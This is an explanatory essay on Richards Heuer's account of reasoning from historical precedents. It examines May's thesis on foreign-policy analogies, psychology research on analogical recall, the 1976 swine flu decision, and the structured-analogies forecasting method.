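# Comparison with historical situations: Heuer's analogy strategy and its pitfalls

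## Heuer's account of reasoning from historical precedents

People who have to judge a situation on incomplete information often reason from what happened in a similar earlier one. Richards J. Heuer Jr., a CIA officer who wrote about how intelligence analysts think, called this strategy comparison. It involves comparing a present case, which someone is trying to understand or forecast, with one or more precedents, which are past situations with known outcomes. Heuer counted comparison among three respectable strategies for reaching a judgement, but he thought inferences from a single precedent were probably more prone to error than most other kinds.

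Heuer took a philosophy degree at Williams College and joined the CIA in 1951. He spent 24 years in operations, which runs the agency's spies, and moved to analysis in 1975. The CIA's obituary, *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, traces his interest in method to the dispute over Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected to the United States. One faction at the agency had built a huge written case that Nosenko was a Soviet plant, and another had built a case that he was genuine. Heuer found each case persuasive in turn, and decided that both sides had picked their evidence the way lawyers do.

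The CIA published Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* in 1999. The book collects, with some updating, articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. In it he applied published experiments from cognitive psychology to the work of estimating what foreign governments will do. The fourth chapter, *Strategies for Analytical Judgment*, sets out the three strategies and first appeared as an article in the summer of 1981.

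### One question, three strategies

Heuer asks at one point whether the Saudi monarchy will last, and the question shows how the strategies differ.

Situational logic treats a situation as unique and reasons from its particular facts and causes. An analyst would identify the groups with a stake in Saudi politics, weigh their power and aims, and work out where the contest between them leads. Heuer reports that analysts who worked this way found little or no current evidence of a serious threat to the royal family. The method can be applied to any situation and can take in a great deal of detail. But analysts who use it struggle to see a foreign ruler's options as the ruler sees them, and they make no use of what scholars have learned from similar cases elsewhere.

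Theory, in Heuer's sense, is a generalisation from many examples of a phenomenon. It states that when certain conditions arise, certain others follow, either always or with some probability. For example, economic development and an influx of foreign ideas are said to destabilise a feudal society. Applied to Saudi Arabia, this theory implies that the monarchy will not last, and an analyst can draw that conclusion long before any hard evidence appears. But the theory doesn't specify when the monarchy will fall, so a believer can still defend it even though the monarchy has survived for more than a quarter of a century since the book was published.

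An analyst using comparison interprets the present case through one or a few precedents. Heuer does not apply this strategy to his Saudi example, but an obvious precedent is Iran, another of his examples, where popular agitation brought down the Shah at the end of the 1970s. Both countries had an authoritarian monarch, oil wealth and rapid modernisation, so an analyst might expect the Saudi king to fall too. The precedent offers a concrete picture of an apparently secure ruler losing power, which neither of the other strategies provides, but it is only one case.

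Heuer uses Iran as a warning about theory. Most Iran specialists believed that a threatened autocrat will use force, and that no crowd can overthrow an autocrat who has the full support of effective security forces. They kept expecting the Shah to survive, even months after strong evidence to the contrary had accumulated. Heuer sees three possible explanations: the Shah was not that kind of ruler, the propositions hold only under conditions nobody had specified, or they hold most of the time and Iran was an exception. Anyone who uses Iran as a precedent faces the same uncertainty. If the Shah fell because of something peculiar to him, his fall is a poor guide to what will happen in Saudi Arabia.

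The strategies overlap in practice. Even an analyst who sticks to the facts of one country needs some implicit theory to decide which facts matter. Heuer prefers situational logic for the short term and theory for the longer run. He would have analysts use both, along with comparison, when first collecting possible explanations, but adds that they rarely have the time or inclination. He describes comparison as a shortcut that people take when they lack both data and theory, or because it is less work.

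### What the inference assumes

Analogy is the form of comparison in which someone assumes that unknown features of the present case match known features of the precedent. Heuer's description of it breaks down into three steps:

1. Someone judges a precedent comparable to the present case, on the strength of features visible in both.
2. Where the present case has gaps, they fill them in from the precedent.
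3. From the completed picture they conclude that the same forces are at work, that the outcome will be similar, or that a particular policy is necessary to prevent a repeat.

The weak point is inferring unknown features of a situation from known ones. Heuer warns that when two situations are alike in some respects, people tend to reason as though they were alike in all respects. An analyst can see oil and monarchy in both Iran and Saudi Arabia, but cannot see whether the Saudi army would hold together under pressure. Inferring the answer from Iran makes sense only if the shared features are relevant to how armies behave.

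Surface similarity is a likeness in actors, setting or wording that need not affect the outcome. Causal similarity is a likeness in the conditions that produced the precedent's outcome, and only this kind justifies using the precedent to fill gaps in what is known about the current situation. To recognise it, an analyst needs either a theory of how such outcomes come about or a close study of what caused the precedent's outcome, and someone who chose comparison because it was quick usually has neither.

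Drawing a policy conclusion from a precedent also requires assuming that a different policy would have changed the outcome. The standard example is the 1938 Munich agreement, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. The usual lesson is that firmness would have stopped him, which may be right, but Britain and France did not try it, so nobody observed the result.

In Heuer's account, a careful analyst specifies the key elements of the present case before searching for precedents. Often, though, a precedent is so vivid that it comes to mind at once, and the person then sees the present mainly in terms of its likeness to the past. Heuer quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote in 1968 that "historical analogies often precede, rather than follow, a careful analysis of a situation". A person who starts from the precedent will look for features that match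 it and can easily miss whatever in the present case has no counterpart in the past.

### May's thesis and the question of cause

Heuer cites the historian Ernest May as evidence that this happens in government. May's *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) traced the influence of historical analogies on American foreign policy. May argues that policymakers, determined to avoid the previous generation's mistakes, adopt the policy that would have suited the earlier situation. When they use an analogy, May writes, they "tend to seize upon the first that comes to mind", and they do not look further, test whether it fits or ask how it might mislead them.

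Heuer illustrates this with three episodes. Policymakers in the 1930s saw their situation as a repeat of the years before the First World War, and chose an isolationism that could have kept America out of that war but did not prevent the Second World War. After 1945, their successors likened communist aggression to Nazi aggression and adopted containment, a policy that could have prevented the Second World War. Later, some opponents of the Gulf War of 1990–91 argued by analogy with Vietnam. Heuer must have added this last example himself, since May's book came out long before that war. May's account of the 1940s also has a different emphasis. Gavin (2021) explains in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* that May faulted Franklin Roosevelt for planning the peace around Woodrow Wilson's mistakes, and so for worrying too much about a German and Japanese revival and too little about the Soviet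 Union.

Heuer's examples vary a good deal in how well they show that an analogy caused a policy rather than just accompanied it.

Isolationism had other causes. The Office of the Historian's *American Isolationism in the 1930s* names the Great Depression as well as the memory of wartime losses, and describes isolationist leaders using history to bolster a position they already held. The details of the neutrality acts of 1935 to 1937 are better evidence for May. According to American Foreign Relations' *Isolationism*, Congress banned the kinds of dealings, including loans, that it presumed had pulled the country into the First World War. The precedent explains why Americans tried to stay out of a war by restricting loans, though it may not explain why they wanted to stay out.

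Containment fits less well. *George Kennan and the Long Telegram*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), recounts how the diplomat George Kennan helped to produce the strategy with his telegram of 1946. In a passage that Air & Space Forces Magazine reprints, Kennan wrote that Soviet power was "unlike that of Hitlerite Germany" because it followed no fixed plan and took no unnecessary risks, and he concluded that the United States could deal with it without a general war. Other officials may well have had Hitler in mind. But CFR credits containment with winning the Cold War, which makes it an odd example of history leading policymakers astray.

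Korea, which Heuer leaves out, is a stronger case for May because American policy changed. In June 1950 the policy was to avoid using military force there. When the North invaded, Harry Truman and his advisers dropped that policy and went to war, which May attributed to a maxim drawn from the 1930s. But the invasion could have changed their minds without the maxim. It is also not settled that fighting was the mistake. Gavin points out that May was writing as America left Vietnam in defeat, when the decision to fight in Korea looked like the error. In 2021 the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued that the failure came earlier, when the United States withdrew the troops who had been deterring the North.

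The Vietnam analogy did not prevail in the debate over the Gulf War, so it cannot have caused the decision to fight. Heuer objected that the terrain in Kuwait and Iraq favoured American forces far more than Vietnam's had, which is a proper causal objection. But the other side had its own precedent in Munich, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2016) found both analogies throughout George H. W. Bush's approach to the crisis. *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process* (Taylor and Rourke, 1995) tested whether the two analogies influenced the decisions of members of Congress. It concluded that ideology and partisanship determined the choices and that members mostly used the analogies to justify them afterwards. This is the most direct evidence against May's thesis, though it covers one crisis and one institution. A legislator explaining a vote has more reason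 to look for a respectable precedent than a president with a few days to respond to an invasion.

In *Learning and foreign policy*, Levy (1994) lists leaders who invoked Munich: Truman over Korea, Anthony Eden over Suez, John Kennedy over the Cuban missiles, Lyndon Johnson over Vietnam and Bush over the Gulf. Their responses ranged from a naval blockade to a long ground war, so the precedent alone cannot have determined their choices. Levy nonetheless holds that such lessons often affect policy far more than the evidence for them warrants. Lebow and Zhang (2024) offer one way to reconcile these points in *History, Learning, and International Relations*, where they write that historical lessons help determine what counts as a threat. On that view, Munich persuaded the five leaders that they faced an aggressor they had to stop, but did not determine how they would stop him. The record supports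 this, but it does not show that they would have chosen better with no precedent in mind.

### Heuer's rule

Heuer writes that the best uses of historical comparison are "to suggest hypotheses and to highlight differences, not to draw conclusions". By a hypothesis he means a possible explanation or conclusion that the analyst still has to test against evidence. The precedent of Iran, for instance, might prompt an analyst of Saudi Arabia to ask whether the army would fire on a crowd, a question that might not otherwise have come up. The analyst would then have to answer it from evidence about the Saudi army, not from the Iranian precedent.

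A hypothesis drawn from history needs a test it could fail, but people tend to look for evidence that confirms their hypotheses. Heuer's chapter describes an experiment in which the psychologist P. C. Wason gave 29 people the sequence 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind it by proposing sequences of their own. The rule was any three ascending numbers. People typically guessed something narrower, such as ascending even numbers, and then proposed sequences that fitted the guess. Those sequences also fitted the real rule, so the guess seemed right. Only six of the 29 had the correct rule when they first thought they had found it, and in a later repetition none of 51 did. Many similarities between the present case and a precedent can mislead an analyst in the same way, because they may exist whether or not events are going to repeat themselves. An analyst learns more by working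 out what should be true now if the precedent holds, then checking whether it is.

Heuer thinks that analysts who can recall more precedents are more likely to find a suitable one, and that those who know the precedents more deeply are more likely to notice how they differ from the current situation. He cites no study for either claim. Both are plausible, since an analyst who knows only Munich can hardly choose a better precedent, but other parts of the book count against them. In the foreword, Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, writes that expertise does not protect analysts from the common errors of analysis. Heuer's first chapter describes specialists on Germany whose generalist supervisors had to push them to see that reunification was under way.

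As an exception to the rule, an analyst may draw a conclusion from a precedent after studying both situations in depth and confirming that they are comparable in all relevant respects. The chapter gives no procedure for deciding which respects are relevant, how large a difference disqualifies a precedent, or what to do when two precedents support opposite conclusions, as Munich and Vietnam did in 1990. Heuer's best-known technique, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, compares rival explanations with the available evidence but does not test whether a precedent fits.

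The chapter's age explains part of the gap. Heuer wrote the original article in 1981. His later update mentions the Gulf War, but the only work by May in his notes is the 1973 book. By then, May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt had published *Thinking in Time* (1986), which gives a procedure for checking an analogy before relying on it. War on the Rocks describes the book as an attempt to survey and improve the haphazard use of history in government. Forecasting researchers later developed another procedure, called structured analogies, in which experts list several precedents and rate how similar each is to the present case. A fixed rule then turns the ratings into a forecast.

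## How to choose precedents without relying on the most vivid one

Heuer's warning about vivid precedents applies before any analysis begins, when a past event comes to mind. Psychologists have studied what determines which event people recall, using stories and puzzles where they already know which earlier example would help.

### What comes to mind

Gentner's *Analogical Reasoning, Psychology of* describes an experiment in which Gick and Holyoak asked people how to destroy an inoperable tumour with radiation. A beam strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy flesh around it, so the best solution is to aim several weak beams at it from different directions. About 10% of people thought of this unaided. Among people who had first read a story about soldiers converging on a fort, the figure was about 30%, and it rose to 80–90% once the experimenters told them to think back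 to the story. Most of them could remember and use the story, but the tumour problem had not reminded them of it.

Gentner and colleagues tested what reminds people of an earlier story. Participants memorised a set of stories and later read new ones, some of which shared characters and objects with an old story (surface similarity) while others shared its pattern of causes (causal similarity). They were two to five times more likely to recall an old story that shared only surface features than one that shared the pattern of causes. Yet when they rated the pairs afterwards, they recognised the good precedents and considered the surface matches a poor basis for inference, including those they had recalled themselves.

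Other psychologists dispute how general this is. In three story-recall experiments, Raynal, Clément and Sander (2020), in *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?*, found that causal structure affected recall more than surface similarity did. The University of Geneva's *The hidden depth of memory* reports their view that people rely on surface clues only when they lack the knowledge to see the deeper structure. Minervino, in *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches*, then found an advantage for surface similarity with one kind of surface match and no difference with another. Surface similarity therefore doesn't always dominate recall, but it is most likely to mislead people who are new to a subject. In Gentner's review, too, people with mathematical training recalled fewer misleading problems than novices did and rejected them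 faster.

Personal experience also affects which precedents people favour. *Comparing Iraq to Vietnam* (Schuman and Corning, 2006) reports a December 2004 survey of 4,068 adults in five American states on whether the Iraq war was more like the Second World War or the Vietnam War. About 60% chose Vietnam and 31% the Second World War. People born after 1956, who were at most children during the worst of the Vietnam War, were less likely than older people to choose Vietnam. Among Republicans with an opinion, 35% of the younger group chose Vietnam, compared with 47% of the older group, and among Democrats the figures were 79% and 89%. A second survey, in Ohio in July 2005, showed the same pattern.

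People who were already middle-aged in 1968 chose Vietnam just as often as those who were then between 12 and 29. Schuman and Corning had also expected Vietnam to weigh most with the younger group, because an old theory holds that events in youth affect people most. The survey named both wars, so it measured which precedent people would accept, not which one they would have thought of on their own. Party mattered more than age. Having lived through Vietnam multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.61, while each step from Republican to independent to Democrat multiplied them by 2.88.

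### How far a precedent moves a judgement

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether misleading precedents influence people's decisions. He gave 42 political science students an invented international crisis and asked what the United States should do. Their recommendations shifted depending on which past crises the description resembled, even though the resemblances had no bearing on the right policy. Gilovich found the same effect in 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches, who rated invented players more highly when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional.

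*When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) used real events and far more people, with 1,282 participants across four experiments. Three of the experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. In the first two, participants read either that the harsh Versailles treaty of 1919 had helped to cause the Second World War or that appeasement at Munich had. They then read an invented newspaper article in which the United States took either a hard or a conciliatory line in nuclear talks with Iran, and estimated the chances that Iran would pursue weapons. If participants applied the lesson they had read, the Munich group should have thought this more likely after the conciliatory line, and the Versailles group after the hard one.

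This pattern appeared mainly among participants who knew little about current events, and neither experiment found it across all participants. In the second experiment, better-informed participants who had read about Munich predicted the opposite of what its lesson implies. The third experiment used the American strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998. Participants who read that the strikes had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001 were more pessimistic about Italy's part in the campaign against Islamic State than those who read that the strikes had prevented something worse. The paper's table of raw averages shows the opposite difference, probably because of a labelling error. The fourth experiment, which compared Catalonia's independence referendum with Kosovo's, found no effect.

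Pooling all four experiments, Ghilani and colleagues estimated an effect of d = –0.08, where d is the difference between groups in standard deviations and the minus sign means that predictions moved in the direction of the lesson. This effect is tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among people whose knowledge of the present case was one standard deviation below average, the effect was –0.24, which is still small. That result fell just short of significance in an analysis that allowed the true effect to differ between experiments.

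The two studies can be reconciled because Gilovich's students knew only what they had read about an invented crisis, which put them all in the position of Ghilani's least-informed participants. The coaches were in that position too, since they knew football but had never heard of the players. Together the studies support the idea that a precedent can sway people who have little other information about a case, and that general expertise doesn't make up for the lack. They don't show that an irrelevant precedent sways officials who have followed a real crisis for months. The studies also differ in what counts as an error. Gilovich's resemblances were irrelevant by design, whereas Ghilani's participants read a causal claim about the past that wasn't plainly foolish to apply.

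### Reasoning or justification

Officials who cite a precedent may have reasoned from it, or may have decided on other grounds and then looked for support. Taylor and Rourke found that members of Congress mostly did the latter in 1991. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, reached the opposite conclusion about the 1965 decisions that took the United States into a ground war in Vietnam. Using declassified documents and interviews with senior officials, Khong argued that the precedents of Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu (the battle that ended French rule in Indochina in 1954) could account for those decisions.

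Public speeches can't show whether history influenced a leader's decision, because the leader has good reason to cite it either way. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, ran three experiments with 4,444 Americans and found that adding a historical analogy raised the belief that a president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. Other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice, worked equally well.

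Private records are better evidence. The U.S. State Department's *Notes of Meeting* record a closed discussion on 21 July 1965 in which Lyndon Johnson and his advisers considered sending about 100,000 more troops to Vietnam. George Ball, who opposed the plan, asked whether the Viet Cong would avoid open battle as they had against the French, and showed Johnson a chart relating casualties in Korea to public support for that war. Johnson asked whether leaving Vietnam would be like leaving Korea, and an adviser replied that it was "not analogous". Henry Cabot Lodge said that staying out carried a greater risk of world war, and compared staying out to "our indolence at Munich".

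Nobody in that room was addressing voters, so the analogies were more than public relations. But the advisers were trying to persuade Johnson, and Ball had argued against escalation before. George H. W. Bush's private papers raise a similar difficulty. The historian Inboden quotes a letter of 31 December 1990 in which Bush asked his children how many lives an earlier use of force against Hitler might have saved. Bush was not seeking their votes, but he had already sent a large army to the Gulf and may have been justifying that decision to himself.

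Two kinds of evidence would do more to show whether an analogy shaped a decision or only justified it. The first is timing, since an analogy that appears in someone's papers before they have taken a position is more likely to have influenced it. The second is whether the analogy explains the specific option they chose. A determined anti-communist in 1965 could have supported bombing, a ground war in the South or an invasion of the North. Someone reasoning from Korea, where China entered the war after American troops advanced towards its border, would have supported fighting in the South but not invading the North. The administration did something close to this, and at the July meeting Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, insisted that American actions must show that the United States was not out to take over the North. This supports Khong's argument, though officials could have feared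 China without thinking of Korea.

### Building the list

People judge precedents better than they recall them, so an analyst needs a way to recall better candidates. The first step, before naming any precedent, is to list the features of the present case that could affect its outcome. Two experiments by Rivas and Trench offer some support for this. When people generated hypotheses about a situation, which requires longer thought than simply being reminded of something, a superficially similar item in memory no longer made the better analogue harder to recall. General wording probably helps too. For Saudi Arabia, "a ruler who depends on the loyalty of his officers" should bring a wider range of cases to mind than "an oil-rich monarchy".

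Next, the analyst lists several precedents, including dull ones and ones with different outcomes. Iran in 1979 is the vivid choice. Libya was also an oil monarchy, and in 1969 army officers overthrew its king without any mass uprising. The kings of Morocco and Jordan kept their thrones through the protests of 2011, and such cases are easy to forget because so little happened. With Libya on the list, the analyst has to ask whether officers are plotting a coup, as well as whether soldiers would fire on a crowd.

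Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tell experts to describe as many precedents as they can before considering how similar each one is. They suspect that people otherwise stop at the first precedent that supports their forecast. In their example, American officials decided to approve an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, relying only on Milford Haven in Wales as the most comparable port. Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near it and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. A longer list of precedents might have included a port with a longer record, and longer lists also tend to improve forecasts, at least among experts who know their closest precedent firsthand.

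The case for including different outcomes comes from *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995), which recommends considering any plausible alternative outcome, not only the opposite one. Its three experiments tested whether this reduces bias by leading people to imagine further possibilities. For Saudi Arabia, that means considering a palace coup or a gradual transfer of power as well as revolution and survival.

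The analyst should also ask which precedent an opponent would choose, since a longer list alone may not remove bias. People can easily think of five precedents that all suit their side. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, did this in a memorandum of 30 June 1965, which Digital History reproduces under the title *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965*. Critics of the war were comparing America's position with that of the defeated French. Bundy compared the two cases in politics, military strength and public opinion, and concluded that the similarities were superficial. France had been a colonial power, divided at home and worn out by seven years of war, whereas Americans were broadly united and 62% approved of Johnson's handling of the crisis.

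Bundy's comparison was more careful than most, but it compared France at the end of its war with the United States near the start of its own. Exhaustion and division at home were partly results of a long war, so their absence in 1965 was weak evidence of whether Americans would suffer them later. Someone trying to make the critics' case would have asked what France was like in the first year of its war. The step works only if the analyst argues for the opponent's precedent before arguing against it.

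When many similar cases exist, their combined record is a better guide than any one story. *Beware the 'inside view'* recounts how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned this in the 1970s, while leading a team writing a school course on judgement and decision-making. After about a year, he recalls, he asked everyone to write down how long the textbook would take to finish, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked Seymour Fox, a curriculum development expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

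To forecast from this record, the team would have started with the figures for the whole group and then adjusted for the particulars of its own case. Of 100 such teams, about 40 would give up, 60 would finish after seven to ten years, and none would finish within 30 months, the most pessimistic estimate in the room. A slightly below-average team should expect to do a little worse, with a somewhat less than 60% chance of finishing, and would probably take longer than seven years.

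Fox knew all this when he wrote down his estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. Like the people who had read about the fort, he had the relevant knowledge but did not use it until someone asked. The team ignored his answer and finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used the book.

Kahneman calls the forecast's accuracy "surely a fluke". The forecast rests on Fox's memory of an unstated number of teams, and he may have recalled the failures more easily than the successes. But two years would have been a sensible estimate only if his figures were wildly wrong. An analyst of the Saudi monarchy has far fewer cases to count, so the conclusion depends more on how closely each one resembles the present.

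## How to test whether two situations are comparable

Heuer did not specify how an analyst should confirm that a precedent is comparable to the present case. Neustadt and May's *Thinking in Time* offers a procedure for officials facing a decision. Another procedure, structured analogies, is for forecasters, and its inventors tested it in an experiment.

### Neustadt and May's lists

Neustadt and May start with the present case, before anyone discusses precedents. Officials sort their information into what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. Then they list how each precedent that people in the room have in mind resembles the present case and how it differs. In its summary of their book, the Good Men Project describes the process as a way to slow down thinking and check for bias.

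Officials then test the presumptions by asking experts what odds they would give and what new information would change their minds. Gina Kolata's *Flu* (1999) reports that Neustadt and May wanted odds because, when experts give different figures, someone can ask why, and each expert has to explain the reasoning in front of the others.

The lists can also support a precedent. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials debated whether a surprise air strike on Cuba would be another Pearl Harbor. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought the comparison worthless. According to *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* (2015), another summary of the book, the debate brought out the differences from the Japanese attack, but the officials remained hesitant because the United States would also be striking without warning.

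### The swine flu decision of 1976

In January 1976 respiratory illness spread through Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. One sick recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. In February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four of the sick men, including the one who died. Experts believed that a virus of this type had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed some 20 million people worldwide. By the end of March, President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate the whole American population.

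Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed the decision from official files and interviews, at the request of the next administration's health secretary. The turning point was a meeting on 10 March, when the CDC's outside advisers on vaccines reviewed the evidence. Neustadt and May's three headings sort that evidence as follows:

- Known: there were 13 confirmed cases and one death, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, so it could pass between people. Health officials had searched for a month and found no such spread anywhere else in the world. People under 50 had no specific antibodies. Manufacturers needed a decision within about two weeks.
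- Unclear: whether the virus would return the following winter, and how severe it would be if it did.
- Presumed: a new strain always leads to a pandemic, pandemics arrive about once a decade, the vaccine was safe, and a pandemic would spread too fast for anyone to start vaccinating after it began.

The next step is to compare the outbreak with the precedent on everyone's mind.

| | 1918 | March 1976 |
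|---|---|---|
| Virus | Swine flu, as experts believed | Swine flu |
| Victims | Young adults hit unusually hard, including soldiers | Army recruits |
| Spread | Worldwide | One army camp |
| Deaths | About 500,000 in the United States | One |
| Treatment for bacterial pneumonia, a common complication | No antibiotics | Antibiotics |
| Vaccine | None | Possible before the next flu season |

The similarity between the victims is a surface one, since almost everyone at Fort Dix was a young soldier. The type of virus could be a causal similarity, but Neustadt and Fineberg note that swine flu was mild when doctors last saw it in people, in the 1920s. The figures for spread and deaths compare a finished pandemic with the start of an outbreak, so it would be fairer to use figures from the first weeks of the 1918 pandemic. Even so, the Fort Dix virus had spread through a crowded camp and then apparently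 disappeared, which experts had not seen a new strain do before.

The committee also worried that one patient in about a dozen had died. If 500 recruits had caught the virus, the death rate was closer to one in 500. The man who died had gone hiking while ill.

New strains had also appeared in 1957 and 1968, and a pandemic followed each time, though neither was as deadly as the one in 1918. These precedents gave reason to expect a new strain to spread, but not to cause mass death. Reuel Stallones, an epidemiologist on the committee, argued that a pandemic had always followed the discovery of a new strain. But the record contained only a few pandemics, and nobody knew how often a new strain had infected some people and died out unnoticed. Any such strains would be missing from the record, which would then overstate the chance that a new strain causes a pandemic.

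The evidence for a regular cycle was just as weak. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu specialist, had written in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every 11 years, citing 1946, 1957 and 1968. Those three dates give only two intervals, and an 11-year cycle would have put the next pandemic in 1979.

Nobody at the meeting gave odds aloud. Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely but expected a fairly mild one. Most of the others later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. A repeat of 1918 also required the virus to be exceptionally deadly, and some members may have given that the same odds. If so, the implied chance of another 1918 was between 1 in 2,500 (2% of 2%) and 1 in 25 (20% of 20%).

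That range matters for the decision. If another 1918 would kill a million Americans, the expected toll is 400 deaths at the low end and 40,000 at the high end. Either figure might justify making vaccine, at a planned cost of $134 million for the whole programme. Injecting 200 million people is harder to justify, because at the low end, leaving milder pandemics aside, a side effect that killed one person in 500,000 would cancel the benefit.

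The people who made the decision never received the odds. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote a memorandum for the White House that referred to a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and included the 1918 death toll among its facts. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, and an official answered "Unknown". Later that morning Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Personal stories of 1918 probably contributed. Mathews's staff had ended up swapping them at a meeting that day, and Theodore Cooper, the department's senior health official, had heard grim ones from his father.

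One committee member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make the group stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. Nobody answered the question, which Neustadt and May thought so useful that they named it after him. Sencer's staff had dismissed storage the day before, because a vaccine takes two weeks to work and flu could cross a city in that time, then soon cross the country by plane. The objection was serious, but the committee could still have set a condition, such as holding the vaccine back if no swine flu appeared during the southern hemisphere's winter, which would end before the American flu season began.

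The pandemic never came. The programme began vaccinating in October and had reached more than 40 million people by December, when officials stopped it to investigate a link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing and sometimes fatal condition. Nobody in March could have known that the virus would not return, and nobody had recognised the link. Neustadt and Fineberg believe that a determined search would have turned up signs of trouble with side effects, but most of Ford's aides disagreed. The rest of the critics' case doesn't depend on hindsight, because the lack of spread, the hundreds of recruits who had resisted the virus, the weak evidence for cycles and the option of making vaccine without using it were all available on 10 March.

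The committee members' private odds are harder to interpret because they recalled them after the pandemic had failed to arrive, and may have remembered being more doubtful than they were. The case also doesn't test the procedure, since Neustadt and May were applying it to a decision whose outcome they knew. Better lists might not have changed that decision. Kilbourne and Cooper both wanted to promote preventive medicine, and Mathews believed that no government could refuse to act and then face voters if the pandemic came.

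### Structured analogies

Structured analogies takes the final judgement away from the people who supply the precedents. Green and Armstrong set out five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the present case, with a list of possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five, who are likely to know of similar cases.
3. Each expert describes as many precedents as possible.
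4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each precedent's similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the outcome on the list that best matches what happened in it.
5. The administrator applies a rule chosen in advance. Green and Armstrong's rule takes the outcome of the precedent with the highest rating.

One expert in their test had to forecast the outcome of a hostile takeover bid for a telephone company and listed a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover matched the outcome "succeeds at about the price offered", so that outcome became the forecast.

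The test used eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute and a confrontation between two countries over a dam. Each had between three and six possible outcomes, so guessing at random would have been right 28% of the time on average. Averaged across the eight conflicts, experts using unaided judgement were right 32% of the time (106 forecasts), hardly better than guessing, while those using structured analogies were right 46% of the time (97 forecasts).

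The method did better in seven conflicts and worse in the nurses' dispute. Most of the gain came from the dam dispute, where accuracy rose from 50% to 92%, and a sports pay dispute, where it rose from 18% to 57%. The average gain across the other six conflicts was about five percentage points. A different set of conflicts could easily have given a much larger or smaller result.

The experts also made their own forecasts after rating their precedents, and were right 42% of the time, compared with 46% for the rule. In the 22 cases where they chose an outcome that their own precedents did not support, they were right 25% of the time, and the rule would have been right 45% of the time. But Green and Armstrong tried four other rules that combined all of an expert's precedents instead of using only the closest, and these scored 39–40%, slightly below the experts. The evidence is therefore better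 for working through precedents systematically than for relying on any particular formula.

These results bear on Heuer's claims that it helps to recall more precedents and to know them more deeply. Experts who listed one precedent were right in 38% of their forecasts, and those who listed two or more were right in 56%. Accuracy was 49% when the precedents came from the expert's own life or that of someone close to them, and 37% when they came from other sources. Accuracy reached 60% when experts listed at least two precedents and had direct experience of the closest one, but that figure comes from only 23 forecasts.

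Experts with five or more years in conflict management were slightly less accurate than those with fewer, and people who rated themselves as experienced with similar conflicts did worse than those who did not. This evidence supports Heuer's claims better if "knowledge" means knowledge of particular precedents than if it means seniority.

It isn't clear that listing more precedents caused the better forecasts. The rule uses only the closest precedent, so a longer list can help only by supplying a closer one. People who recall several cases may simply be better forecasters, though one result counts mildly against this. Green and Armstrong classed forecasts as unaided judgement when experts tried the method but could think of no precedent, and these experts were right 34% of the time, no worse than other unaided experts.

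Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the methods at random. Structured analogies took more effort and drew fewer replies, so the experts who completed it may have been more motivated or better informed. The study covered only eight conflicts, so it gives a reason to try the method but not a reliable estimate of how much it helps.

### How the procedures can mislead

In both procedures, people write down why two cases are alike, which can make a poor match look better. In *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well pairs of stories matched. In one story, a hawk gives feathers to a hunter who has shot at her and missed, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at hawks again. The true analogue is about a country that sells computers to an attacker and receives a similar promise. A surface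 match also involves a hunter and a bird, this time an eagle, but the hunter breaks the promise and kills the eagle with an arrow made from her own feathers.

In the first experiment, with 72 students, those who wrote down reasons before rating gave an average rating of 3.8, compared with 3.4 for those who did a crossword instead. The students who wrote reasons listed more than six similarities for every difference. In the second experiment, with 128 people, writing reasons raised the average rating for surface matches from about 2.9 to 3.5 but left the average for true analogues at about 3.9. Writing reasons made people only slightly worse at telling the two apart, and in the first experiment this effect was not statistically significant.

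Sieck and colleagues suggest that people write about shared characters and actions because a shared pattern of causes is harder to put into words. Neustadt and May's lists offer some protection because the analyst must list differences as well. Structured analogies also offers some, because the same precedent still ranks first if writing inflates every rating equally. Neither method helps if all of an analyst's reasons are about surface features. For each likeness, the analyst should explain how it contributed to the precedent's outcome, and drop it if they can't. For Fort Dix, that test would have ruled out the likeness that the victims were soldiers.

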